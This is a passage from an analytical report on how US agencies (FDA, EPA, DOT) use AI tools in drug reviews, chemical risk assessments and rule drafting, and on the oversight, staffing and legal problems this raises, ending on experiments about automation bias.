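Neither the FDA's announcements nor the press and legal accounts of Elsa give an error rate for its summaries or cite an independent evaluation. A program called REN Bench tests the output of language models against the agency's own data, but Skadden's account of the conference contains no results from it. Officials reported 98% accuracy for AI-assisted redaction, the blacking out of trade secrets before the agency releases documents. Redaction is a different task from summarizing, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what they counted. If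 it means that the software hides 98 of every 100 confidential passages, a release with 500 such passages would expose about 10.

A small error rate would matter for summaries too. If 2% of statements were wrong and the errors were independent, a 40-statement summary would have a 55% chance of containing at least one error. The FDA could measure the error rate fairly cheaply by running Elsa on applications it has already decided and asking experienced reviewers to check the summaries for false statements and missing limitations.

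These accounts also don't identify any approval, refusal or safety warning that Elsa changed. The closest example is a pilot programme from May 2026 in which the FDA uses AI to pick low-risk facilities for shorter, one-day inspections. According to Skadden, officials also acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about drug advertising, although the agency had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement or external communications. Neither example shows that the outcome for a company would have been different without AI. Outsiders would find it hard to detect Elsa's influence on a drug review, because the final document wouldn't necessarily show that a reviewer had started from its summary.

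### Fewer reviewers and new leaders

Checking Elsa's output requires enough people with enough time. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, two months before Elsa's launch, and began to rehire some of them in May. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A shortage gives the remaining reviewers a good reason to use Elsa and less time to check it. An experienced reviewer is also hard to replace and may be the only person to notice that a summary omits an important study.

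The people who introduced Elsa have also left. By late July 2026, Makary had resigned, and Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, had gone (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy specialist, said it was unclear who now led and governed the agency-wide work. President Trump nominated Heidi Overton as commissioner in August, but she was still awaiting confirmation in mid-November.

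On 16 November 2026 the FDA updated its public description of how it uses AI, which it now calls super intelligence. Staff may use it in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). In the food programme, scientists are to use its output to inform their analysis, not replace it. The FDA also announced two councils to oversee its use of AI, one for external policy and one for internal operations. It seems to have planned them for some time, since Akin Gump's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025) described two very similar councils sixteen months earlier, when Makary and Walsh were still in charge.

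## The Environmental Protection Agency: a chatbot that contradicted its administrator

When the FDA launched Elsa, some of the tool's first answers about vaccines conflicted with the health secretary's public statements. A similar conflict arose over climate change at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits pollution. In May 2025 the EPA gave all its staff a chatbot that described global warming as a danger to public health. At the time, the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, was preparing to withdraw its official finding of that danger.

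### The 2009 endangerment finding

Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set emission standards for new vehicles if the administrator judges that those vehicles contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This judgement, called an endangerment finding, does not require proof of harm, and the administrator decides how much risk is enough.

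In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases count as "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act. EPA made its endangerment finding two years later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the evidence came mainly from three large scientific assessments by the US Global Change Research Program, the UN's climate panel and the National Research Council. EPA concluded that warming would cause more deaths from heat, more ozone pollution, wider spread of some diseases and more harm from extreme weather. It acknowledged that farming might benefit in the near term, but expected the long-term effects to be bad.

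EPA also had to show that vehicles contributed to the problem. In 2005, American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and 23% of the country's. Once EPA had made both findings, the Act required it to regulate, and it issued standards for cars in 2010 and for larger trucks in 2011. Only the vehicle standards depended directly on the endangerment finding. EPA's rules for power plants and oil and gas facilities cite it as scientific support but have their own legal basis.

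### What the chatbot told three employees

EPA's administrative office released the chatbot on 22 May 2025. *EPA’s new AI tool disagrees with Zeldin on climate change* (Chemnick, 2025) reported answers that three employees had obtained and shared anonymously. In one, the chatbot called climate change "real" and attributed it largely to human activities such as burning fossil fuels. In others, it listed extreme weather, insect-borne diseases and shortages of food and water among the threats.

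At least one answer seems to have been wrong, because it named electricity generation as the largest source of US climate pollution, although transport now emits more. Electricity generation emitted more than motor vehicles in 2005, according to the 2009 finding, so the model may have repeated old text. The mistake was politically relevant because observers expected that EPA would soon argue that power plants contribute too little to warrant regulation.

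EPA told Chemnick that work on the tool had begun under President Biden and that a pilot version had been running since the previous autumn. According to the chatbot's answers, OpenAI had developed it and it ran on Microsoft's cloud service. Such answers are weak evidence of a model's origin, but Beth Simone Noveck, a professor who studies AI in government, thought they pointed to a contract with Microsoft for a customised model.

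The office sensibly barred employees from using the chatbot as the decision-maker in any EPA activity and required them to check its answers for accuracy and bias. It also warned that an answer "may be convincing, but it may be wrong".

The chatbot's answers are not additional evidence for climate science, because a model usually repeats the majority view of the scientific sources in its training text, including any mistakes. An EPA scientist who wanted to challenge Zeldin had much better evidence in the assessments themselves.

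### Five authors and their critics

Zeldin announced in March 2025 that he intended to repeal the finding, and EPA published a proposed rule on 1 August, according to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The proposal included legal arguments and an attack on the science that drew on *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, a report the Department of Energy had released in July.

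Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors: the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. All were known for arguing that mainstream assessments overstate the danger. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but thought the warming would probably do less economic damage than most people believe.

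The replies were quick and mostly hostile. Climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised a response by more than 85 researchers, who accused the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting it. In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that later research had strengthened it. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a balanced membership.

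A government may reasonably ask for a dissenting view, and the "Gold Standard" science order encourages dissent, but all five authors were dissenters. Wright could predict roughly what their report would say from who they were, so he didn't need to tell them what to write.

### The final rule

By the time EPA announced the repeal on 12 February 2026, it had dropped the attack on the science. E&E News observed in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* that the agency offered legal arguments instead. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) notes that Zeldin still has concerns about the 2009 analysis but is not making a new finding to replace it.

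EPA's main argument is that section 202(a) covers only pollution, such as smog, that harms people through local or regional exposure, so Congress never gave it the power to regulate vehicles because of global warming. EPA supports this with the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Its opponents can cite the Supreme Court's 2007 decision, so EPA has to distinguish the "air pollutant" in that case from the "air pollution" that must endanger people under section 202(a).

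EPA also argues that the standards are futile. It cites modelling in which ending greenhouse gas emissions from every vehicle in the country would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them. As a rough illustration, if the world's future emissions cause another 1.5°C of warming and American vehicles are responsible for 4% of it, eliminating those vehicles' emissions would avoid about 0.06°C.

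That is a small number, but if the world's emissions were divided into 25 sources of the same size, the argument would excuse each of them. EPA anticipated this in 2009 and wrote that contributors "must do their part" even if their shares are small. The two administrations could agree on the 0.06°C and still disagree about whether avoiding it is worth the cost. In terms of the solvent example, the final rule is therefore much closer to an open policy choice than the proposal was. EPA changed its reading of the law and left the scientific question unresolved.

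It may have done so because a legal argument was safer. If EPA had made a new scientific finding, judges could have compared it with the National Academies' report. A legal victory would also last longer, because if the courts agreed that the Act does not allow the standards, a later president could not restore them without Congress.

The economic analysis is harder to defend. In 2024 EPA estimated that the latest vehicle standards would bring net benefits, but in 2026 it estimated net benefits from repealing them in three of four scenarios. The Congressional Research Service warns that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison, and notes that the 2026 analysis does not estimate the health effects of other air pollutants. Cleaner engines and electric cars also emit less soot and smog-forming gas, so leaving out these health effects probably makes repeal look better.

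Environmental groups sued in February and a group of states in March, according to AIP's *The Week of March 23, 2026* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington has moved slowly. In August it had not yet set a timetable for the main arguments, according to a complaint in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that favours the repeal. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young plaintiffs pursues its challenge, according to Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (2026).

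### Did the chatbot's answers matter?

There is no public evidence that the chatbot's answers about global warming reached Zeldin or changed the text of the rule. He announced his plan for the repeal two months before most employees could use the chatbot, and the rules for its use barred them from treating it as a decision-maker. EPA justified the repeal with statutory arguments and climate modelling. An employee may still have used the chatbot to summarise a document during the work on the repeal.

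The EPA case shows that AI does not always favour whoever is in charge. Ordinary employees asked the model about climate change, and it gave them the mainstream answer. In the humanities grants case, AI did favour those in charge, mainly because Justin Fox of DOGE wrote a question that almost invited a "yes". If Zeldin's aides had asked the EPA model for the best arguments that vehicle emissions are too small to matter, it would probably have supplied those too.

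But the chatbot did not restrain Zeldin either. A leader can close a chatbot that gives an unwelcome answer, whereas a career scientist who gives one may put her objection in writing, resign or testify. The tool therefore favoured the leadership in a weaker sense, because an agreeable answer would have been useful to Zeldin and he could ignore a disagreeable one without consequence.

### How leaders can influence a tool

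Zeldin ignored the chatbot, but an agency's leaders can also change the answers such a tool gives everyone else. The crudest way is to buy a different model. This might not change the answers on climate change much, since most large models are trained on similar text.

A system instruction, the kind of standing instruction behind the FDA's custom agents, is more precise. An instruction to "present the causes of warming as disputed" would alter thousands of answers, and employees usually couldn't tell it was there. Even a harmless-looking instruction to "answer only questions about current EPA policy" would have removed the climate answers once the policy changed.

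Leaders can also choose which documents the model searches. If the library contained the Energy Department's report but not the National Academies' reply, employees would read only the five dissenters' views, even though every quotation would be genuine and every citation correct. The effect is the same as choosing the report's five authors, but that choice was visible because their names were on the cover.

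At EPA, political appointees have a formal part in such choices. *EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025) describes a governance board that decides the agency's AI priorities and approves its policies. The deputy administrator chairs the board, which includes political leaders. Elected governments are entitled to oversee what their agencies buy, and nothing public suggests that the board has tampered with the chatbot's answers. But an employee who suspected tampering would need to see the system instruction and the list of documents to check.

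The last method is procurement. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be truthful, which includes giving priority to scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for its model's removal.

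Read literally, the order protects the EPA chatbot's answers because they were truthful summaries of the science. It also seems to forbid developers from giving the chatbot a hidden instruction to dispute those answers. It may not restrain an agency that adds such an instruction itself, since its conditions are aimed at suppliers.

Much depends on what officials regard as ideology. Trump's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion, but on the same day the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended removing references to climate change and other subjects from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Maslin lists that framework among the tools EPA uses. Removing the references would not by itself change any model's answers, but a supplier could take it as a hint. A company that might lose a contract over an answer has a reason to make its model vaguer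 about global warming, even if nobody at the agency asks it to.

### Pressure on chemical risk assessments

EPA also decides whether chemicals in everyday products are safe enough to stay on sale. Its scientists estimate how toxic a chemical is and how much of it people absorb, then compare the exposure with a level they consider safe. In 2026 several of them complained that their superiors were pushing for lower estimates.

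Raw Story's *Trump officials pressuring agency to approve risky products in absurd tests* reports that current and former employees told CNN their supervisors pressed them to play down risks. If an assessment showed a risk to someone who dips both hands into a chemical, one employee said, a supervisor might ask about one hand, or one finger. Suppose two hands absorb 1.6 times the safe dose. One hand then absorbs 0.8 times the safe dose, so the chemical passes. The arithmetic is correct but irrelevant unless people really use only one hand, and the employee said staff had no basis for such scenarios.

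EPA replied that it uses "realistic exposure scenarios rather than defaulting to compounded worst-case assumptions". This is a serious argument, because three cautious assumptions that each triple the estimated dose produce an estimate 27 times the typical dose, which may exceed anyone's actual exposure. Toxicologists often start with such an estimate on purpose, because a chemical that passes is very likely to be safe and one that fails deserves a closer look with better data.

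A training video obtained by the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) gives some idea of how EPA now handles the closer look. According to PEER's press release, *Video Shows how Chemical Safety Reviews Weakened* (2026), a senior scientist in the video tells about 80 colleagues, "when it passes, stop". She also asks where staff could most efficiently refine the parts that do not pass. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews*, describes the new approach as streamlined and focused on results.

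The advice is sound if each refinement replaces a guess with a measurement, but dangerous if staff may choose among several assumptions that the data can't distinguish. Suppose a harmful chemical has a 20% chance of passing under each assumption. If staff try five and stop at the first pass, and the chances are independent, the chemical has a 67% chance of passing. To remove the bias, staff would have to look just as hard for reasons a passing chemical might be unsafe.

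Other changes have tied the agency's science more closely to its political leadership. In 2025 EPA closed its separate research office and put a smaller successor inside the administrator's own office. Work there that serves the scientific needs of EPA or other agencies "must be supported by appropriate political leadership", according to a memo quoted in E&E News' *EPA sets ‘no surprises’ science policy, reassigns researchers*. Maureen Gwinn, the career official who wrote the memo, told Congress in June 2026 that she wanted to be sure the research agreed with the administration's priorities. She acknowledged some project delays but said it was too early to tell whether the science had got better or worse, according to Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026). Republicans on the committee argued that the new structure helps scientists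 talk to the people who write the rules.

In the spring, deputy administrator David Fotouhi issued a directive that undermines the toxicity values from EPA's IRIS programme, which many regulations and permits rely on. He shares the chemical industry's view that the programme's scientists are too cautious. One critic quoted in Radio Free's *A huge setback new EPA directive could weaken hundreds of chemical regulations* (2026) predicted that companies would use the directive to contest any rule based on those values. EPA denied that the directive would put people at risk. The deputy administrator also chairs the AI governance board.

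### AI tools that EPA uses and tools it is considering

None of the staff who described this pressure mentioned AI in the published accounts, but EPA does want more of it in chemical reviews. Borst (2025) reports in *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* that the agency's internal inventory listed 103 AI projects in August 2025, up from 17 in late 2024. Most of these numbers are weak evidence of real use. In National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm reviewed the public inventory and judged adoption to be "much more aspirational than real".

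The table separates the tools for scientific evidence by how far they had got when these sources described them.

| Tool | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Literature screening software | Finds relevant studies for chemical assessments and extracts data | In use |
| Literature ranking | Orders studies for reviews of air quality standards | In use |
| Pesticide data extraction | Makes company submissions easier to compare | Not yet deployed |
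| Study evaluation | Rates the quality of studies on preset criteria | Trial |
| "AI Chemist Assistant" | Searches for data on a chemical and similar ones | Planned |
| "EcoVault" | Summarises studies and answers questions about them | Planned |

The first entry comes from EPA's web page on systematic review. The study evaluation trial comes closest to an expert's judgement. The law firm attributes a plan for such screening to EPA's AI strategy, but Maslin's document doesn't contain one. AWS's post *Accelerating workflows with generative AI* describes the system best, though AWS built it with EPA and has an interest in selling it.

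At present, two EPA scientists read each study and rate it on points such as how the researchers measured exposure. The ratings run from "good" to "critically deficient", and a third scientist breaks ties. In the trial, Anthropic's Claude produced the ratings using nine preset criteria, and scientists could change any of them. AWS says that processing 250 studies cost about $40, compared with 500 hours of staff time, and that the results were 85% accurate when measured against earlier human ratings. If that figure applies to individual ratings, about 340 of the 2,250 would have differed from the scientists' ratings.

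When the model and the scientists disagreed, the team typically concluded that it could improve the prompt. That is a natural way to develop a tool, but it means the wording of the criteria determines many of the ratings. EPA told Borst it wanted AI to make its reviews "more efficient and robust", and its policy forbids staff to rely on AI answers without thoroughly verifying them.

### How an exclusion rule changes the evidence

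A systematic review is an attempt to find and assess all the relevant research on a question. The National Academies explain that scientists set the rules in advance, which makes it harder for anyone to drop studies because of their results. However, the rules can still favour one answer.

Suppose researchers have published ten comparable studies of liver cancer among workers who use a certain glue. Four are large and rely on confidential medical records. The other six are small, and their data are public. Someone adds the criterion "exclude studies whose underlying data are not publicly available".

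| Evidence the expert sees | Workers | Cancers expected | Cancers found | Risk compared with normal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | 46,000 | 46 | 67 | 1.46 (1.13 to 1.85) |
| Six studies with public data | 6,000 | 6 | 7 | 1.17 (0.47 to 2.40) |

The expert would conclude from all ten studies that the glue probably raises the risk of liver cancer, but if she saw only six, she would correctly report that the evidence is inconclusive. She would apply the same standards in both cases, and nobody has asked her to alter a finding. The criterion has a respectable purpose, because other scientists can check public data more easily, but it excluded 87% of the workers from the evidence before she started reading.

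A human assistant applying the same rule would have excluded the same studies. Software matters mainly because it is cheaper. If screening takes 500 hours, an agency will do it once. If each screening costs $40, an official could try ten sets of criteria in an afternoon for $400 and keep the one under which the chemical passes. That would fit uncomfortably well with "when it passes, stop", but there is no evidence that anyone at EPA has done it.

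The software's effect also depends on where in the process it is used. In the AWS trial, a scientist still sees a study that is rated poorly and can disagree with the rating. A relevance filter, which EPA already uses, can remove a study from the review. The expert could still catch a wrongful exclusion if she received a list of excluded studies with the reason for each, and the result calculated with and without the disputed rule.

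Outsiders have not learned how EPA's filters work. In March 2026, PEER requested records on AI screening tools for seven chemicals, among other things, according to Mondaq. The request does not show that EPA used AI on those chemicals. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), EPA replied that it had found only its public inventory and its impact assessments for "high-impact" tools, and it withheld the assessments. PEER and its partner appealed in September. Even if they win, they may learn little about how EPA selects studies, because the only deployed tool that the agency classifies as high-impact helps it choose which hazardous-waste sites to inspect.

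## Transportation safety rules drafted with Gemini

In December 2025, officials at the US Department of Transportation (DOT) showed staff how an LLM could write a rule. DOT sets safety standards for aircraft, trucks, trains and pipelines, and its leaders planned to draft new ones with a version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six employees. The plan would give AI a more direct role in rulemaking than EPA's screening software, which affects what studies an expert reads before writing a rule.

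### The usual path of a safety rule

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) sets out the steps the department follows to make rules. The table applies them to a hypothetical standard for automatic brakes on heavy trucks.

| Step | What happens | Where engineering judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Staff gather crash reports and test results, and ask a task force of senior officials for permission to start | Deciding which failures cause crashes |
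| Technical analysis | Staff estimate the costs and benefits of possible standards | Estimating how many crashes each standard would prevent |
| Draft | Engineers, economists and lawyers write the binding text and a preamble that explains it | Choosing what to test and under which conditions |
| White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules | Judging whether a requested change would weaken the standard |
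| Public comment | Anyone can send data or objections, typically for 60 days if the rule is significant | Outside engineers may notice what the staff missed |
| Reply and final rule | The department answers every significant issue and publishes the final text | Deciding which objections are right and how to fix the text |

Some of the judgements in this process have little to do with engineering. The economists put a dollar value on each death prevented, for instance, and the department's leaders decide how much cost to impose on truck owners.

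The department gives its reasons in the preamble, which is usually much longer than the binding text. The preamble must identify the evidence behind the rule, and that evidence must be the best and most relevant the department knows of. Before a draft goes to the White House, a "regulatory quality officer" reviews its technical soundness and lawyers review its legal basis.

### "Good enough"

The U.S. Department of Transportation's October 2025 AI strategy, *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, had already named "AI-assisted rulemaking" as a way to reduce regulatory burden. Daniel Cohen invited colleagues to the December demonstration. Global Government Forum's *US transport department ‘to use AI to draft regulations’* (2026) identifies him as the assistant general counsel for regulation.

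More than 100 employees attended, and several described the event to ProPublica. The presenter told the audience that Gemini could produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds and do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He called most of what goes into a preamble "word salad". He asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the binding text. The presenter was not very worried about fabrication, because staff would correct the drafts.

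At a January meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone." He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for OIRA, in 30 days.

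The quoted notes don't show Zerzan distinguishing between a correction to a filing form, where a good-enough draft would harm nobody, and a braking standard. Under the department's procedures, the general counsel also has the final word on legal questions and sends each rule to the Secretary for approval, so Zerzan, who wanted more rules faster, was also responsible for stopping legally weak ones.

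The 30-day target leaves little time for engineering. The U.S. Department of Transportation gives its reviewing offices 7 days to comment on a draft and the drafters 14 days to respond. If both take the full time, 9 days remain to gather the evidence, analyse it and write the rule.

The claim that Gemini can do 80% to 90% of the work also depends on how one measures work. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours of staff time, including 200 hours of writing. A tool that does 90% of the writing would save 180 hours, or 18% of the total, minus the time staff spend checking the result. It could save much more only if it also did the analysis.

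Staff objected that rule writers need to know the subject, existing regulations and case law, and that some rule writers had decades of experience. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, who was DOT's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules, and warned that people would get hurt. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. As at the FDA, that leaves fewer people to check the tool's output.

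### From author to checker

One employee understood the presenter to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". An engineer who writes a truck safety standard herself starts with the crash reports. She might notice that some trucks crashed at the bottom of long hills, where hot brakes had lost much of their force, and add a test with hot brakes. If she starts with a finished draft instead, she may not notice that this test is missing.

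Gemini's draft might require a loaded truck to stop from 60 mph within 25 feet, and might call for testing only cold brakes. The engineer will probably catch the first fault at once, because no truck can stop in that distance and the figure was obviously meant to be 250. The second fault is much harder to catch, because every sentence about the cold-brake test may be correct and there is no sentence about hot brakes for her to check. To find the gap, she has to work out from the crash reports which hazards the rule should cover.

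Fluent prose makes a reviewer less likely to look closely at a draft. A human drafter who doesn't understand brakes tends to write vaguely about them, and readers can take that vagueness as a sign to look more closely. An LLM can write smoothly even about a subject it has covered badly. The staff at the demonstration noticed that the binding text was missing because they knew that every proposed rule has it. A missing section on hot brakes would be harder to notice, because no standard format requires one in a braking rule.

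Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, thinks agencies can use LLMs for much of this work if they supervise them like junior employees. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) argues that staff should not use a model where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the analysis. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but would find it much harder to check a model's claim that the rule is consistent with all relevant decisions. A claim that a draft covers all the relevant hazards is similarly hard to check.

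An agency could reduce the problem by having its engineers list the hazards before they see the draft. They would then compare the draft with their list, and the model might add a hazard they had forgotten. This takes longer than 20 minutes, but it keeps the most important engineering judgement with the engineers.

If an engineer needs two eight-hour days to check one draft and Gemini needs 20 minutes to write one, a colleague could produce 48 drafts while she checks the first. Ascher therefore wants the agency to generate no more text than its staff can review, whereas Zerzan's remark about flooding the zone suggests generating text without that limit.

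### Finding rules to repeal

In a presentation leaked in July 2025, DOGE proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. According to ProPublica, which cites the Washington Post's report on the leak, DOGE's program would also draft the repeal documents "for attorneys to edit".

Agencies used at least part of this. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, describes how the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used a tool called SweetREX, which seems to belong to the same effort. According to Ascher, the Treasury has also reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents. None of these accounts gives an error rate, so it is unclear how often the tools are wrong.

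Under one of Trump's orders, agencies must identify at least 10 existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each significant new regulation. Software that can read thousands of pages could help staff find candidates for removal, such as duplicated forms and references to obsolete equipment, which few people would miss.

The criterion can cause trouble here, as it did with the humanities grants. If an official asks a model to flag every provision that the statute does not specifically require, the model will flag the hot-brake test. Congress typically tells an agency to make trucks safe and leaves the details to its engineers, so the statute would not specifically require most of the engineering in a safety rule. The reason for the test may also be in a crash investigation from thirty years ago that nobody gave the model.

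The airbag case showed that an agency must give good reasons for repealing a rule, just as it must for issuing one. If a tool finds 1,000 candidates for repeal in a week, the agency has up to 1,000 explanations to write, and it will be tempted to have the same tool write them.

### Sorting public comments

A controversial proposed rule may attract many thousands of public comments. Agencies have used software to group these for years, and several are now using or testing LLMs to summarise the arguments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already analyses comments with a generative AI tool, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

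An agency must answer every significant issue raised in public comments, however few people raise it. This makes sorting the comments risky, because one can matter more than all the others. Suppose 10,000 people write about the truck standard. Most send form letters about its cost, and one retired mechanic explains what happens to hot brakes. If the software files his comment under "concerns about testing", the engineers may never read it, although they could have used it to fix the omission in the draft.

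A spot check would probably miss the mechanic's comment, because staff who read a random sample of 500 comments would have a 5% chance of seeing it. Ascher suggests two better tests. Staff could run the tool on the comments from an old rule and compare its summary with the one staff wrote at the time, or they could pick out comments on the new rule that they consider significant and check whether the tool found them. He thinks it is still unclear whether an agency can verify such summaries without redoing the work.

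Former officials quoted in the journalists' summary warn that courts may overturn actions that relied on these tools. A court can overturn a rule if the agency failed to answer a significant comment, regardless of why the agency missed it. A tired intern can also overlook a comment, so the useful comparison is between the tool's error rate and the intern's.

### Whose reason is it?

Under the Supreme Court's 1943 *Chenery* decision, a court judges a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule, and government lawyers cannot defend it later with better ones. A preamble written by Gemini would meet this requirement, because the department would publish it with the rule. Senior officials often choose an option first and leave their staff to write the explanation, and judges rarely ask who wrote it.

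But the stated reason should be one the agency actually relied on. Wilbur Ross, the Commerce Secretary in the Dorian affair, said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected his reason because it seemed contrived.

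An LLM makes it very easy to produce a contrived reason, possibly by accident. Suppose the head of the truck agency drops the hot-brake test because manufacturers complain about the cost. An aide asks Gemini to "explain why testing cold brakes is sufficient", and it writes that brakes rarely overheat in normal use. No engineer has reached that conclusion, but a reader of the preamble would assume that the agency's engineers had. The official could have said openly that the test costs too much, but the reason she publishes is closer to the edited finding in the solvent example.

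If an official reads the draft, checks it against the evidence and adopts its argument, the reasoning is probably the agency's, whoever or whatever wrote the first version. If she signs it unread, a court might never find out, because judges normally presume that officials have done their job and look only at the file the agency compiled. The ruling on the humanities grants suggests that an agency cannot disown what its chatbot wrote, but this doesn't show that anyone at the agency ever held the view.

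The prompt would often be the best evidence. In an AI policy dated 26 August 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) says it will keep prompts and outputs for 7 days and then destroy them automatically. Employees must first move any official records to a proper filing system. If the aide doesn't think of his prompt as a record, the department will destroy it long before a 60-day comment period ends.

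Some lawyers also see a problem in how agencies buy these models. An article on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that the rules for buying commercial products make it hard to demand a model's training data or audit logs. It concludes that an agency generally cannot buy a model this way, use it in rulemaking and still comply with the Administrative Procedure Act. That conclusion seems too strong when the agency uses the model for drafting. If engineers can defend every claim in the preamble from the crash data, a court does not need Gemini's training data. The argument is more persuasive when the agency relies on the model's judgement, for example that no comment raised a new safety issue.

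### The case for drafting with AI

Slow rulemaking can lead to preventable deaths. If the truck standard would prevent 40 deaths a year, and Gemini helped the department bring it into force six months sooner, that would save 20 people. DOT also has to review most of its regulations every ten years, and the most expensive ones every five, with a smaller staff than before. Ascher, who does not support the administration's plans, expects the next administration to face the same staff shortage and want the same help.

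A model can also help keep rules consistent. DOT's rules must not conflict with other federal regulations or needlessly duplicate them. A model could compare a draft with thousands of pages of existing rules and find, for example, that two of them define "heavy truck" differently. An engineer can confirm such a finding in a minute. A model can also look for counterarguments or turn an engineer's notes into plain English.

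These benefits disappear if speed leads to omissions. If the faster standard leaves out hot brakes and so prevents only 36 deaths a year, the slower and better one will have prevented as many deaths in total five years after the faster one takes effect. After that, 4 more people die each year under the faster standard until someone corrects it.

Ascher attaches several conditions to his support. A person must validate everything the model writes and check every citation. Staff need enough time to do this, and senior staff should also review the output when an error could hurt people. Staff should ask the model for objections and uncertainties without hinting at the desired answer, and reviewers should see the prompts. Staff should also ask important questions more than once, since the answers may vary. He regards any plan to automate most of a rulemaking task, including DOT's, with "extreme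 skepticism".

DOT's policy meets some of these conditions. A "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate AI results used in a final action document, though components can request waivers from the policy. It is unclear whether a proposed rule counts as such a document, and deleting prompts after a week makes it harder for reviewers to see them. Proofreading can also miss errors, as in the posted copy of the policy, which bears the Secretary's signature but gives its effective date as "July XX, 2026".

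### The rule at the aviation agency

In the one actual case ProPublica reported, a DOT employee briefed on the matter said the department had used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished in January 2026. The article did not name the rule or its subject, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency has since published it. It is also not known how much of the draft came from AI or how much the staff rewrote.

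Zerzan had called DOT "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing". The department's public list of AI uses, the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), was last modified in October. Under the department's AI policy, data officers are to enforce rules on labelling AI material "to the greatest extent practicable", so someone reading a new safety standard might not learn that Gemini had drafted it.

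## Experiments on how people use machine advice

The Department of Transportation expects its staff to correct Gemini's drafts, and officials at the FDA and the Department of Veterans Affairs have also said that people check their tools' output. Researchers have tested how well people do this. In the solvent example, automation bias could lead the administrator to trust a one-page AI summary over her toxicologist, and selective adherence could lead her to trust it only when it supports 5 ppm. She could also reason well from a summary that overstates the evidence. Most experiments cover only one of these problems, so a reassuring result on one doesn't rule out the others.

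### Three experiments in the Netherlands

The most relevant test of how officials treat an algorithm's advice is Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). They asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a secondary school's board, as parents and other lay people in the Netherlands sometimes do. The school had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. The scenario drew on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score, despite a record of good teaching.

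Participants saw a table that gave, for each teacher, a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. The researchers told a random half of the participants that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95% accurate.

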